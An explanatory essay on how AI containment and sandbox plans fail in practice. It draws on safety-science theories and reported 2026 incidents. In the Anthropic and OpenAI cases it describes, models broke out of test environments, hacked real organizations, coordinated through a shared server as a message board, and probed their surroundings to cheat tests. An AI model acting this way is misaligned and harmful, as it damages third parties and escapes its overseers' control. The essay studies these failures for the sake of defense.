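# Can people and institutions reliably carry out plans to contain and secure powerful AI?

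## Containment plans and the people who must carry them out

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, for example by cutting it off from the internet. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, the AI company Anthropic told its model Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in a contractor's test setup had left the connection open. While looking for its practice target, Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

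Plans for containing and securing powerful AI take many forms. Testers put a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for training or testing. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, guard the model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's safeguards. Governments restrict exports of the chips that such models need. Each of these plans works only if people configure, fund and maintain it. Most of the debate about containment has been about whether the plans are good, but people may fail to carry out even a well-designed plan.

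"Containment" can also mean emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the word for stopping an incident already under way by targeting the data centers, networks and power supply that a runaway system depends on. In the older sense, containment means limits that people set in advance and then have to maintain, often for years during which nothing happens.

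### Design, implementation and the model

An implementation failure occurs when a safeguard is sound but people do not put it in place, maintain it or enforce it as designed. The open internet connection in the Claude tests is an example. In a reassessment published in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it believed the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

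A design failure is a safeguard that would not have worked even if everyone had carried it out as planned. The same tests had one of these too. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of the records after the tests had finished. Staff could do that job perfectly and still stop nothing, since any break-in would be over by the time they looked. Anthropic also conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. That layer would have held if somebody had built it properly, but it seems fair to fault the design as well, because a plan that fails after one ordinary mistake is a poor plan. A clearer case, with no such mistake involved, came from OpenAI the same summer, when its models got out of a sealed test environment through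 a software flaw that nobody had known about.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as its makers intend. By September it had changed its mind and found that the models had tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish the task.

None of the three can be singled out as the real cause, because changing any one of them would probably have been enough to prevent the attack or cut it short. If the connection had been closed, Claude could not have reached anyone. If a monitor had been able to block actions as they happened, the attack would have ended early. A more cautious model would have stopped at the first sign of a real target. The people who left the connection open and the model that misbehaved therefore both bear responsibility.

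The line between design and implementation also shifts. Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, argued in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that better implementation of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, but added that this may stop being true as models become stronger. If that is right, an adequate sandbox can become inadequate without being changed, and even diligent staff would then be carrying out a plan that no longer works.

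Implementation risk is the probability of implementation failures combined with the harm they would allow. A lapse that happens once in ten years but exposes the weights of a dangerous model may be a far larger risk than a weekly lapse that exposes nothing, though both are hard to quantify.

### Who carries out a plan

Engineers write the network rules that seal a sandbox, and somebody has to check that the rules hold. Managers decide whether to delay a test by a day for that check. On-call staff respond to alarms and decide whether to halt a run. Outside the company, regulators read what developers report and choose whether to act on it, and customs officers compare a crate of chips with its paperwork. Users may or may not check an AI's answer before they rely on it.

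Contractors deserve more attention than they usually get. Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers, says it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Because developers share the firm, its mistakes can affect more than one of them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert whom Semafor interviewed, said that blocking internet access during testing, the measure that failed, was a matter of "basic control measures".

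These people have different employers and different information, and whoever writes the plan commands only a few of them. Anthropic traced the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and neither company knew of it at the time. Irregular has since proposed a clearer process for writing down and agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions. The need for such a process is easy to miss because plans tend to describe safeguards as properties of the machine. The statement "The sandbox has no internet access," for example, is true only when someone has blocked that access.

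### The AI box

The early literature on containment centered on the AI box, a sealed computer holding a smarter-than-human AI that can affect the world only by exchanging text with its makers. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested the claim that a human guard could simply refuse to let such a system out. He played the AI in a private chat lasting at least two hours, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. He offered each gatekeeper money for keeping him in, $10 in the first test (March, against Nathan Russell) and $20 in the second (July, against David McFadzean). Both gatekeepers let him out. He has refused to explain how he did it, and he calls the results strictly anecdotal evidence.

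The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second test limit the experiment to whether an AI can persuade a single gatekeeper to release it. The gatekeeper has sole power over the release and the social right to grant it, and may not consult a committee or stop talking to the AI before time is up. Only a voluntary release counts, so the AI does not win if the gatekeeper grants it a restricted internet connection, even one that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Yudkowsky remarks that where security is lax enough, a real AI might escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", but he excludes that possibility from the test.

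Yudkowsky's rules are reasonable for testing whether a mind can talk its way past a determined person, which requires ruling out other ways to escape. But they assume nearly everything that a real containment plan has to secure: the box exists and has no other openings, and the guard is on duty, understands the danger and pays attention. The volunteer playing the guard only had to do this for two hours. Yudkowsky saw that institutions might matter but left them for later, suggesting that others try variants such as a committee of gatekeepers, or a gatekeeper who is physically able to free the AI but has no right to.

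Ten years later, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the "oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They reviewed the methods of controlling one and found the results discouraging. They thought that every project should have physical controls but that these would not be enough to make an oracle safe, and they found the other methods variously insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. This is again a judgment about design. The advice on physical controls is sound, but it leaves open how many projects would follow it. Confinement was still well regarded as a stopgap. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed the field's proposals for managing the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, and listed confinement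 and oracle AI among the most promising for the medium term.

Some researchers did ask whether operators would build containment systems at all. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) observed that the measures proposed up to then seemed too burdensome for competitive projects to implement. They recommended looking for less burdensome measures and starting early, so that researchers could fit containment into their ordinary infrastructure and check it without having to get it perfect on the first try. This advice is still sound.

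Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, challenged the assumption that builders will want to confine their AI. If one cautious group confines its system and another later frees a similar one on purpose, the first group's success may be worth little. A company might free a system to profit from handing work to it, or for fear of losing to a rival that has done so. Others may think confinement unethical, be confident (rightly or wrongly) that their system is safe, or be desperate enough to take the risk. Sotala also noted that AI research at the time used no confinement safeguards and that many systems were already connected directly to the internet, but granted that researchers reasonably thought those systems too weak to matter. Sotala further argued that even successful confinement may not help much if people come to act on whatever the AI recommends. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual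 highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, added criminal and terrorist motives, and the possibility that creators might put an AI in control of a major corporation.

Writers on AI containment did consider that people might open the box themselves, but mostly imagined them doing so by choice. They wrote far less about operators who want a box and mistakenly believe they have one. That case comes up in Yudkowsky's example of the janitor and in Babcock and colleagues' hope that researchers would have time to check their work.

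Events since 2023 have borne out the commercial part of Sotala's argument. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot with live web search, and the following month OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services. Developers have since sold agents that run code and operate a browser for customers. The developers sold this access as part of the product, so no AI had to persuade a gatekeeper to grant it.

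The developers never meant to box these products, so this is not in itself a record of failed containment. In Yudkowsky's picture the machine starts out sealed and someone must decide to connect it, whereas present-day models are normally connected and someone must remember to isolate them for a risky test or before release. Sometimes the people in charge decide against isolation for good reasons. Irregular argues that cyber tests without internet access can lose realism, since real attackers use the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude a live connection in a separate 2026 test, which also ended in unauthorized actions.

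### Five ways a sound plan fails

A containment plan may never be carried out, even if nobody decides against it. A landlord can buy smoke alarms and leave them in their boxes because fitting them is tedious and something else is always more urgent. Babcock and colleagues saw the same danger in burdensome containment.

People may also put a safeguard in place but configure it wrongly. Suppose a family sets its burglar alarm every night, unaware that the installer never wired the back door. This kind of failure is dangerous because the safeguard appears to be working. The family sleeps better than it would with no alarm and has stopped checking the door. To find the fault, someone has to open the back door while the alarm is set and listen for it, because a written assurance that the alarm works won't reveal the missing wiring.

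A safeguard that worked at first can also erode. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because doing so might teach a model to hide what it is doing. The company traced the fault to several misconfigurations, and during the search it found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. It froze changes to its production training environments for about a month to rebuild the system. Erosion can happen even when the safeguard does not change. Irregular notes that people constantly register new web domains, so a company name that was fictional when a tester chose it may later belong to somebody.

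Non-enforcement is another kind of failure, in which the equipment works but a person does not act as the plan requires. For example, a guard at the front desk waves familiar people through without looking at their badges. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged defective training environments, but human reviewers in some cases dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers were not necessarily lazy. Irregular reports that in cybersecurity tests, where suspicious activity is expected, most existing monitoring tools also flag legitimate actions, so a person who dismisses such a flag will usually be right.

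Finally, people may remove a safeguard on purpose, as a carpenter takes the guard off a saw because it slows the work. Sotala's reasons for releasing an AI voluntarily are all of this kind, and the competitive ones probably matter most. Yet some removals are defensible. Developers switch off a model's ordinary protections against misuse during cyber tests to measure what the model can do without them. Anthropic's condition for doing this is that the test environment properly contAin the model. In the 2026 tests, the company had deliberately removed one safeguard while relying on another that a misconfiguration had already disabled.

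## Why organizations fail to carry out their own safeguards

Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants failed to carry out sound safety plans long before AI developers existed, and researchers have been trying to explain why since the 1970s. Their main explanations differ, and so do the remedies they imply. Better tools and training should help if safeguards fail because individuals make mistakes. But if they fail because a system is too complex for anyone to understand, training may achieve little, and extra safeguards could make things worse.

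### Slips, mistakes and violations

In the early 1970s, the British psychologist James Reason was making tea when his cat began howling to be fed. He mixed up the two tasks and spooned cat food into the teapot. As Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) recount in *Good and bad reasons*, he saw that the error was far from random and began collecting everyday errors from himself, his wife and his students.

In Reason's classification, a slip is an error in carrying out the right plan, and a lapse is forgetting part of it. A mistake is a fault in the plan itself, even if the person carries the plan out perfectly. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule. People commit violations out of habit, because they cannot meet their targets with the equipment they have, or occasionally to do harm.

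Slips, lapses and mistakes can all unseal a sandbox. An engineer may mistype an address in a network rule (a slip) or forget to close a connection after maintenance (a lapse). The open connection in the Claude tests looks more like a mistake, since it came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor. A reminder can catch a lapse but not a mistake, because the person who made the mistake believes the sandbox is sealed.

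In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) criticized the habit of responding to errors with blame, retraining and poster campaigns. He cited a finding from aircraft maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless, and argued that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. Dismissing the person who made the error therefore leaves their successor likely to make a similar one.

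James Reason pictured an organization's defenses as slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer, whether an alarm, a procedure or an attentive operator, has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in every layer line up. Some holes are active failures, which are errors and violations by the people at the controls. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers build in, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, and these may lie dormant for years.

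Reason predicted from this that accidents would be more likely where latent conditions had accumulated, and that senior people would have more power than junior ones to create these conditions. He also predicted that inspectors could find latent conditions before an accident, which they can seldom do with a particular slip. On this view, Irregular's fast turnaround would be worth examining however skilled its staff are, because Reason lists time pressure as a latent condition.

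It is less clear how much the model explains. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that it treats the layers as independent and the alignment of the holes as partly random. A budget cut, for example, can open holes in every layer at once. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason conceding that no crucial experiment could refute the model and saying that he never intended it as science of that kind. Its users also disagree about what the picture means. When Thomas Perneger surveyed health professionals who felt comfortable with the model, only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. The model is useful for prompting questions when inspecting a safety plan, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether the plan will fail.

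### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would have accidents even if everyone running them acted faultlessly. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article on the theory, attributes this to a combination of two properties. A system is interactively complex when small failures can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot understand. It is tightly coupled when its processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can retract a bad decision and another teacher can take over a class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear plants have both properties, so Perrow argues that accidents there, however rare, are inevitable and in that sense "normal".

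Perrow's model case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things failed, three of which had failed before. The fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one failure alone, but together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the high-pressure water injection, as they had been trained to, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and Perrow thinks the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

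Accidents of this type result from a system's design, and more diligence would not have prevented them. Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon, scale back or redesign the most dangerous of these systems.

Perrow also said that such accidents are rare. Far more often, a single part or person fails in a way that somebody could have prevented, and he gives several reasons why nobody does. Managers push for output. Investigators tend to blame operators, because the company can then replace the operators and keep the plant as it is. Companies can also shift the consequences of accidents onto others. Perrow describes a large reinsurer that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully, so it cut its property inspectors and signed up riskier buildings. Its losses rose, but the currency gains more than covered them. Petrochemical firms handed their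 most dangerous maintenance to contractors with inexperienced staff, whose deaths did not count in the industry's safety statistics.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) compared Perrow's ranking of industries with each industry's accident record and found a poor match. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most accident-prone group, but nobody has ever detonated a nuclear weapon by accident, and airliners seldom crash. Mining, which he ranked fairly low, has always been dangerous. They also cite chemical plants, but this is unfair to Perrow, whose chart puts those among the risky systems. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's coupling partly from how often it had accidents.

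Their more constructive point is that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct an error. A test environment that holds a model's risky actions until a monitor clears them leaves similar room to correct errors, which the Claude tests lacked. But the open connection was a single, familiar fault that a routine check would have found, so it was not a normal accident by Perrow's own standard.

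### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing seven astronauts, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Perrow attributes the accident to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. But Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the records for years, concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people who approved the flight had mostly followed the rules. She argued that they had gradually come to accept departures from a standard because earlier departures had caused no visible harm, a process she called normalization of deviance.

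Each booster joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup, and hot gas was not supposed to damage either one. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded a primary O-ring. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, calculated how much erosion a seal could survive and judged that the damage was within that limit. When erosion recurred on later flights, participants in formal reviews compared it with the limit, accepted it again, and came to expect damage that the design did not allow for.

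In January 1985 a shuttle launched after a cold spell, with its seals at about 53°F (12°C), and gas got completely past a primary seal. Some Thiokol engineers began to suspect the cold. But a later flight in warm weather also came back with damage, so the pattern was not obvious, and the flights continued.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch below 53°F, the temperature of their coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected that the data did not support such a limit. Thiokol asked for a break to confer privately. During the break, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favor of launching, over their engineers' objections, and Thiokol told NASA of the decision.

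In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They stress that the burden of proof had reversed in the shuttle program. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but later anyone urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe. The backup seal made this reversal easier. Leveson and colleagues note that it persuaded decision-makers that the shuttle would survive if the primary seal failed, but the failure of one seal led to the failure of the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables safeguards that people had assumed were independent.

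If Vaughan is right, an audit for rule-breaking will miss the problem, because everyone can follow a procedure while the standard it applies shifts. A long period without a catastrophe is not much reassurance either. Perrow cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years that had the potential to be as disastrous as the 1984 release in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. They weren't, because the other conditions for a catastrophe happened to be missing.

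Barkett and colleagues find the same drift at Boeing. To compete quickly with a new Airbus, Boeing modified its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and somebody judged each change acceptable. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), left much of the safety analysis to Boeing's own employees, and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. Faulty sensor data then triggered the software on two flights of the modified aircraft, the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing had pointed to the system's good record on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

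Researchers chose all these cases because they ended in disaster, which limits what the cases can prove. Perrow pointed out that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody checks the plants that had both conditions but no accident. The cases can also fit more than one theory. Barkett and colleagues reinterpret Three Mile Island as a case of normalization, because operators had long handled anomalies with informal workarounds and without systematic reporting. They call this reading complementary to Perrow's, and they may be right, but a case that fits both theories does little to help us decide between them.

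### Organizations that seldom fail

In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that avoided serious failures, including US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of an electricity grid. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports on the carriers. A carrier launches and lands jets on one short, crowded deck, with a young crew that turns over almost completely about every forty months. By Perrow's reasoning, it should fail spectacularly at some point, but the researchers found that crews were devoted to making no errors and came close to that goal.

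They credited the way the Navy organizes the work. Training is continuous, and nearly everyone aboard teaches someone while learning the next job. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to suspend operations on seeing a danger, and is not punished for being wrong. Looking back after thirty years, Roberts lists further conditions in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. In an emergency, whoever has the expertise makes the decisions, whatever their rank. Managers monitor the work and step in only when something is about to go wrong. Crews send critical information through several channels and check one another's work. Reason thought perhaps the most important trait was a shared preoccupation with failure. Such organizations expect errors, rehearse for them, and treat a small one as information about the whole system.

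To save money, the Navy shortened one aircraft carrier's preparation for deployment by two weeks. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw noticeably higher risks to people and equipment. Although this was not quite a test, the carrier's reliability evidently depended on continued spending on preparation, and a modest cut was enough to weaken it.

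Leveson and colleagues doubt that many organizations could copy the aircraft carriers. Two of the original researchers had described the organizations they studied as having nearly full technical knowledge and stable processes, which most hazardous industries lack. These organizations also gave up unusually little to be safe. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather without much consequence, whereas a company with a product to ship loses money by waiting. The point about stability is less clear for the carriers, because after 1946 their crews had to adopt jets, angled decks and new landing systems with no manual for combining them. But Roberts notes that all the organizations took many years to become as good as they were when her group observed them.

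AI developers fit this description poorly because they do not fully understand their models and they replace them within months. The naval practice of letting a junior sailor abort a landing may transfer better than the rest. Leveson and colleagues point out that a junior sailor can safely hold this power because the decision only goes toward a safe state. Halting a cybersecurity test is much the same, since a false alarm wastes some hours of work.

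Organizations can also lose their reliability quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship, killing nine people. According to a newsletter article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), two crew members failed to question their commander, though their jobs required it, and the ship lost its culture of reliability within hours. Roberts concedes that her field has the opposite problem from accident researchers, because most studies still start with organizations that the researchers already think are reliable, or ought to be.

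In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined a harder case. The US nuclear-weapons system had every reason to be careful and, seen from outside, an excellent record. Sagan searched its history for accidents and near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

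Sagan tested both theories against his incidents and judged high-reliability theory inadequate. Perrow, who has a stake in the debate, says the book shows that competing interests within the system made training ineffective and often prevented learning from accidents. Sagan later argued that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good. Leveson and colleagues reply that his near misses could equally show that the system was lucky or that it was robust. That is a fair point about outcomes, but somebody had wired a safeguard wrongly and nobody discovered the error before a crisis. The practices of a high-reliability organization should have caught it, even if another layer held that night.

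### The surgical checklist

Studies of surgery come closer to measuring how much protection is typically lost between a plan and its execution, which disasters and success stories don't show. Researchers have evaluated much the same surgical safeguard twice, first in a closely supported trial and then after a government mandated it.

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Many are elementary, such as confirming who the patient is and where to cut. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) describes a study that introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths in hospital fell from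 1.5% of the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8% of the 3,955 studied after it, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control hospitals, so other changes, or the staff's knowledge that researchers were watching, may explain part of the improvement.

In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The hospitals reported using the checklist almost universally. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Complications fell only from 3.86% to 3.82%.

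Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a founder of patient-safety research, argued in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study that the most likely explanation was that staff had not really used the checklist. Ticking a box does not protect patients if the team skips the step, and three months is a short time to change how surgeons work. The opposing view is that the checklist never had as large an effect as the earlier study reported. Fewer patients were dying in Ontario to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and the earlier study's uncontrolled design may have exaggerated the benefit.

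The Ontario figures cannot settle this because the hospitals reported their own use, and no observers were in the operating rooms. The eight-hospital study gives Leape some support. It tracked six basic safety steps, and even with researchers present, the share of patients who received all six rose only from 34% to 57%. If surgical teams fell that far short while being observed, near-universal use across a province is hard to believe. Whether or not Leape is right, anyone who had forecast Ontario's results from that study would have been badly wrong, and could not have seen this coming from the compliance reports.

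A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangers trigger which safeguards. If the developer states that it has completed every check in the framework, that statement is the same kind of evidence as those hospital reports. Kroll and colleagues make the related complaint that, despite many competing standards for how AI companies document their datasets and models, little research has examined whether this documentation makes systems safer.

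### Applying the theories to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are vulnerable to the same drift as NASA and Boeing, through four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance. The ordinary division of labor keeps warnings from people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. Outside oversight loses its independence.

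Their evidence from inside AI companies is uneven. They argue by analogy that production pressure has shifted the burden of proof, just as it did at NASA. The analogy is plausible, but three of the four works they cite for it, including a mathematical model of an arms race, date from 2018 or earlier and are too old to document how today's developers decide on a release.

Structural secrecy has better support. Several safety researchers have left AI developers and publicly explained why. Jan Leike, for example, resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety. These are insiders' accounts, but they come from people unhappy enough to leave, and they describe priorities more than specific safeguards that lapsed.

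As evidence of weak oversight, the paper can point to the checkable fact that developers largely write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks. The conclusion that this will end as it did at Boeing is again an inference from one industry to another. To show that passing a test proves little, the paper also cites OpenAI's report on the escape of its models from a test environment in July 2026. But the models used a flaw that was unknown at the time, so the case is poor evidence that anyone had grown used to a known danger.

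Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as "conceptual rather than empirical" and grant that AI developers are far more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were. They also accept that the departures, and the repeated revisions of safety frameworks, are consistent with learning as well as with drift. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift.

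Kroll and colleagues use more research on practitioners. They draw six lessons from past disasters, including the dangers of constant rush, suppressing bad news, and holding human operators responsible for errors they could not realistically catch. They cite studies in which people who build AI systems reported that incentives and organizational structures hindered their work, and that they struggled to use internal tools for safety and ethics. They conclude that these studies validate their lessons, which seems too strong. The studies deal largely with fairness and ethics, and one team's inability to get a biased model delayed is only suggestive evidence about whether another team can seal a sandbox. For the lesson on bad news, they rely on the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and former Meta employee Frances Haugen's testimony about Instagram. They also reject concern about hypothetical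 future AI as a distraction, so applying their lessons to containing much more powerful systems goes further than they do.

Kroll and colleagues' most encouraging example comes from the technology industry. In site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running, a team gets an "error budget", a set amount of failure that it may cause. Once the team has used it up, the company can hold back new features. Leaders can usually override this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think the system works because leaders commit themselves before they are under pressure, and because outages damage the business. An open connection in a sandbox, by contrast, does the company no harm until a model uses it.

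Two other publications from July 2026 offer more opinion than data. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that people come to treat AI failures as normal in their everyday work before anyone recognizes them as hazards, but they say they do not estimate how common this is. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them.

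The most direct evidence comes from developers' own disclosures, which so far fit Reason's account better than Vaughan's. The open connection was a mistake in Reason's sense, and Anthropic's messy training code was a latent condition. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings as false alarms. This is the closest example to normalization, but the reviewers may simply have misjudged individual warnings. Showing normalization would require a record of their decisions over many months, with the reviewers tolerating more as each dismissal passed without visible harm.

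## Test environments wrongly believed to be sealed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident mostly describes the attack, but it also gives the dates on which OpenAI staff saw that something was wrong. The first was in late May, more than six weeks before the breach.

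### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes with no direct internet access and, as is usual in such tests, with the filters against hacking switched off. It deliberately left one opening so that the models could install software from an internal package server, which many sandboxes shared and which could fetch files from outside.

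In May, during training, some agents (models working through a task on their own) could not finish tasks because they could not reach a file. They began leaving notes for one another on the package server, and by May 26 some had found a way through it to the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, as well as cases of unauthorized internet access. The access continued into June. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom the team told.

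Anyone who saw this knew that the sandbox was not sealed, and someone with authority over the training run could have paused it. The internal research model that later led the attack was training during these weeks, and OpenAI found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. This probing became more common over one of the runs that produced the model. Because nobody acted in May, the gap in the sandbox stayed open, and this probably also helped teach the model to look for such gaps.

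On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

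OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. They may have thought that the hacking test explained the hacking alarm, and Irregular's complaint about false alarms suggests that this reasoning is often right. But the agents were supposed to attack only their assigned targets, which did not include the package server. The staff apparently did not yet know about the administrator access, but they did know that agents meant to work in isolation were working together. Their advice implies that they could have had the run stopped, though it is unclear who had final authority.

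The agents overloaded the server, which went down late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had taken full control. They took the server offline within hours. By the end of July 6 they had rebuilt it, revoked the login the sandboxes shared, blocked the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

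This was a quick and competent response to a compromised server but a poor response to a leaking sandbox, because the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another. They did not understand this even though responders had established it on June 27 and another team had seen it in May. Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" describes this well.

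Cyber tests resumed on July 7. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and they went on to exploit a different, previously unknown flaw. In one sense this is a design failure, since the sandbox would have leaked even if everyone had followed the plan. But the people who restarted the tests knew, or could have learned from colleagues, that agents had already taken over the same kind of server through a flaw its maker had missed, so it was reasonable to expect another, even though nobody could have identified it in advance. OpenAI does not describe any attempt to have its models probe the rebuilt server under supervision before the restart.

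Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on a new message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert OpenAI finally acted on came on July 19, when agents in other runs attacked its own systems. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, after finding Hugging Face logins among the agents' files.

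Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI reported that the related models were shut down by July 23. It halted all training and use of the research model on July 25, and found one more version to shut down on July 29. It is now building a tool that can halt every test of a given kind at once.

OpenAI had an incident response plan, but it is unclear what the plan required of staff at each point. The company cites no rule then in force that required anyone to stop a run when a sandbox leaked. It has promised to define which model behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause or end a run, which suggests that there was no such rule, or none that staff could easily apply. If the old plan did not cover these matters, the staff who let the run continue broke no rule, and stricter discipline would have achieved little.

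Under the new procedure, OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas at NASA it had shifted to those who wanted to stop. The company also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but staff had also received alerts in June and early July.

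The three decisions to continue, each made after a leak that had done no visible harm, look more like normalization of deviance than the escape itself does, but different people may have made them without knowing about the others. It is impossible to tell which from the evidence available, all of which comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, studied how the agents behaved, but their work did not cover the company's own investigation. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is still reviewing how staff handle such incidents.

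### An open connection at Anthropic

Nobody at Anthropic was looking for warnings until OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted the company to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on July 23, halted all its cyber tests that day, and found three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. Neither of the two organizations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

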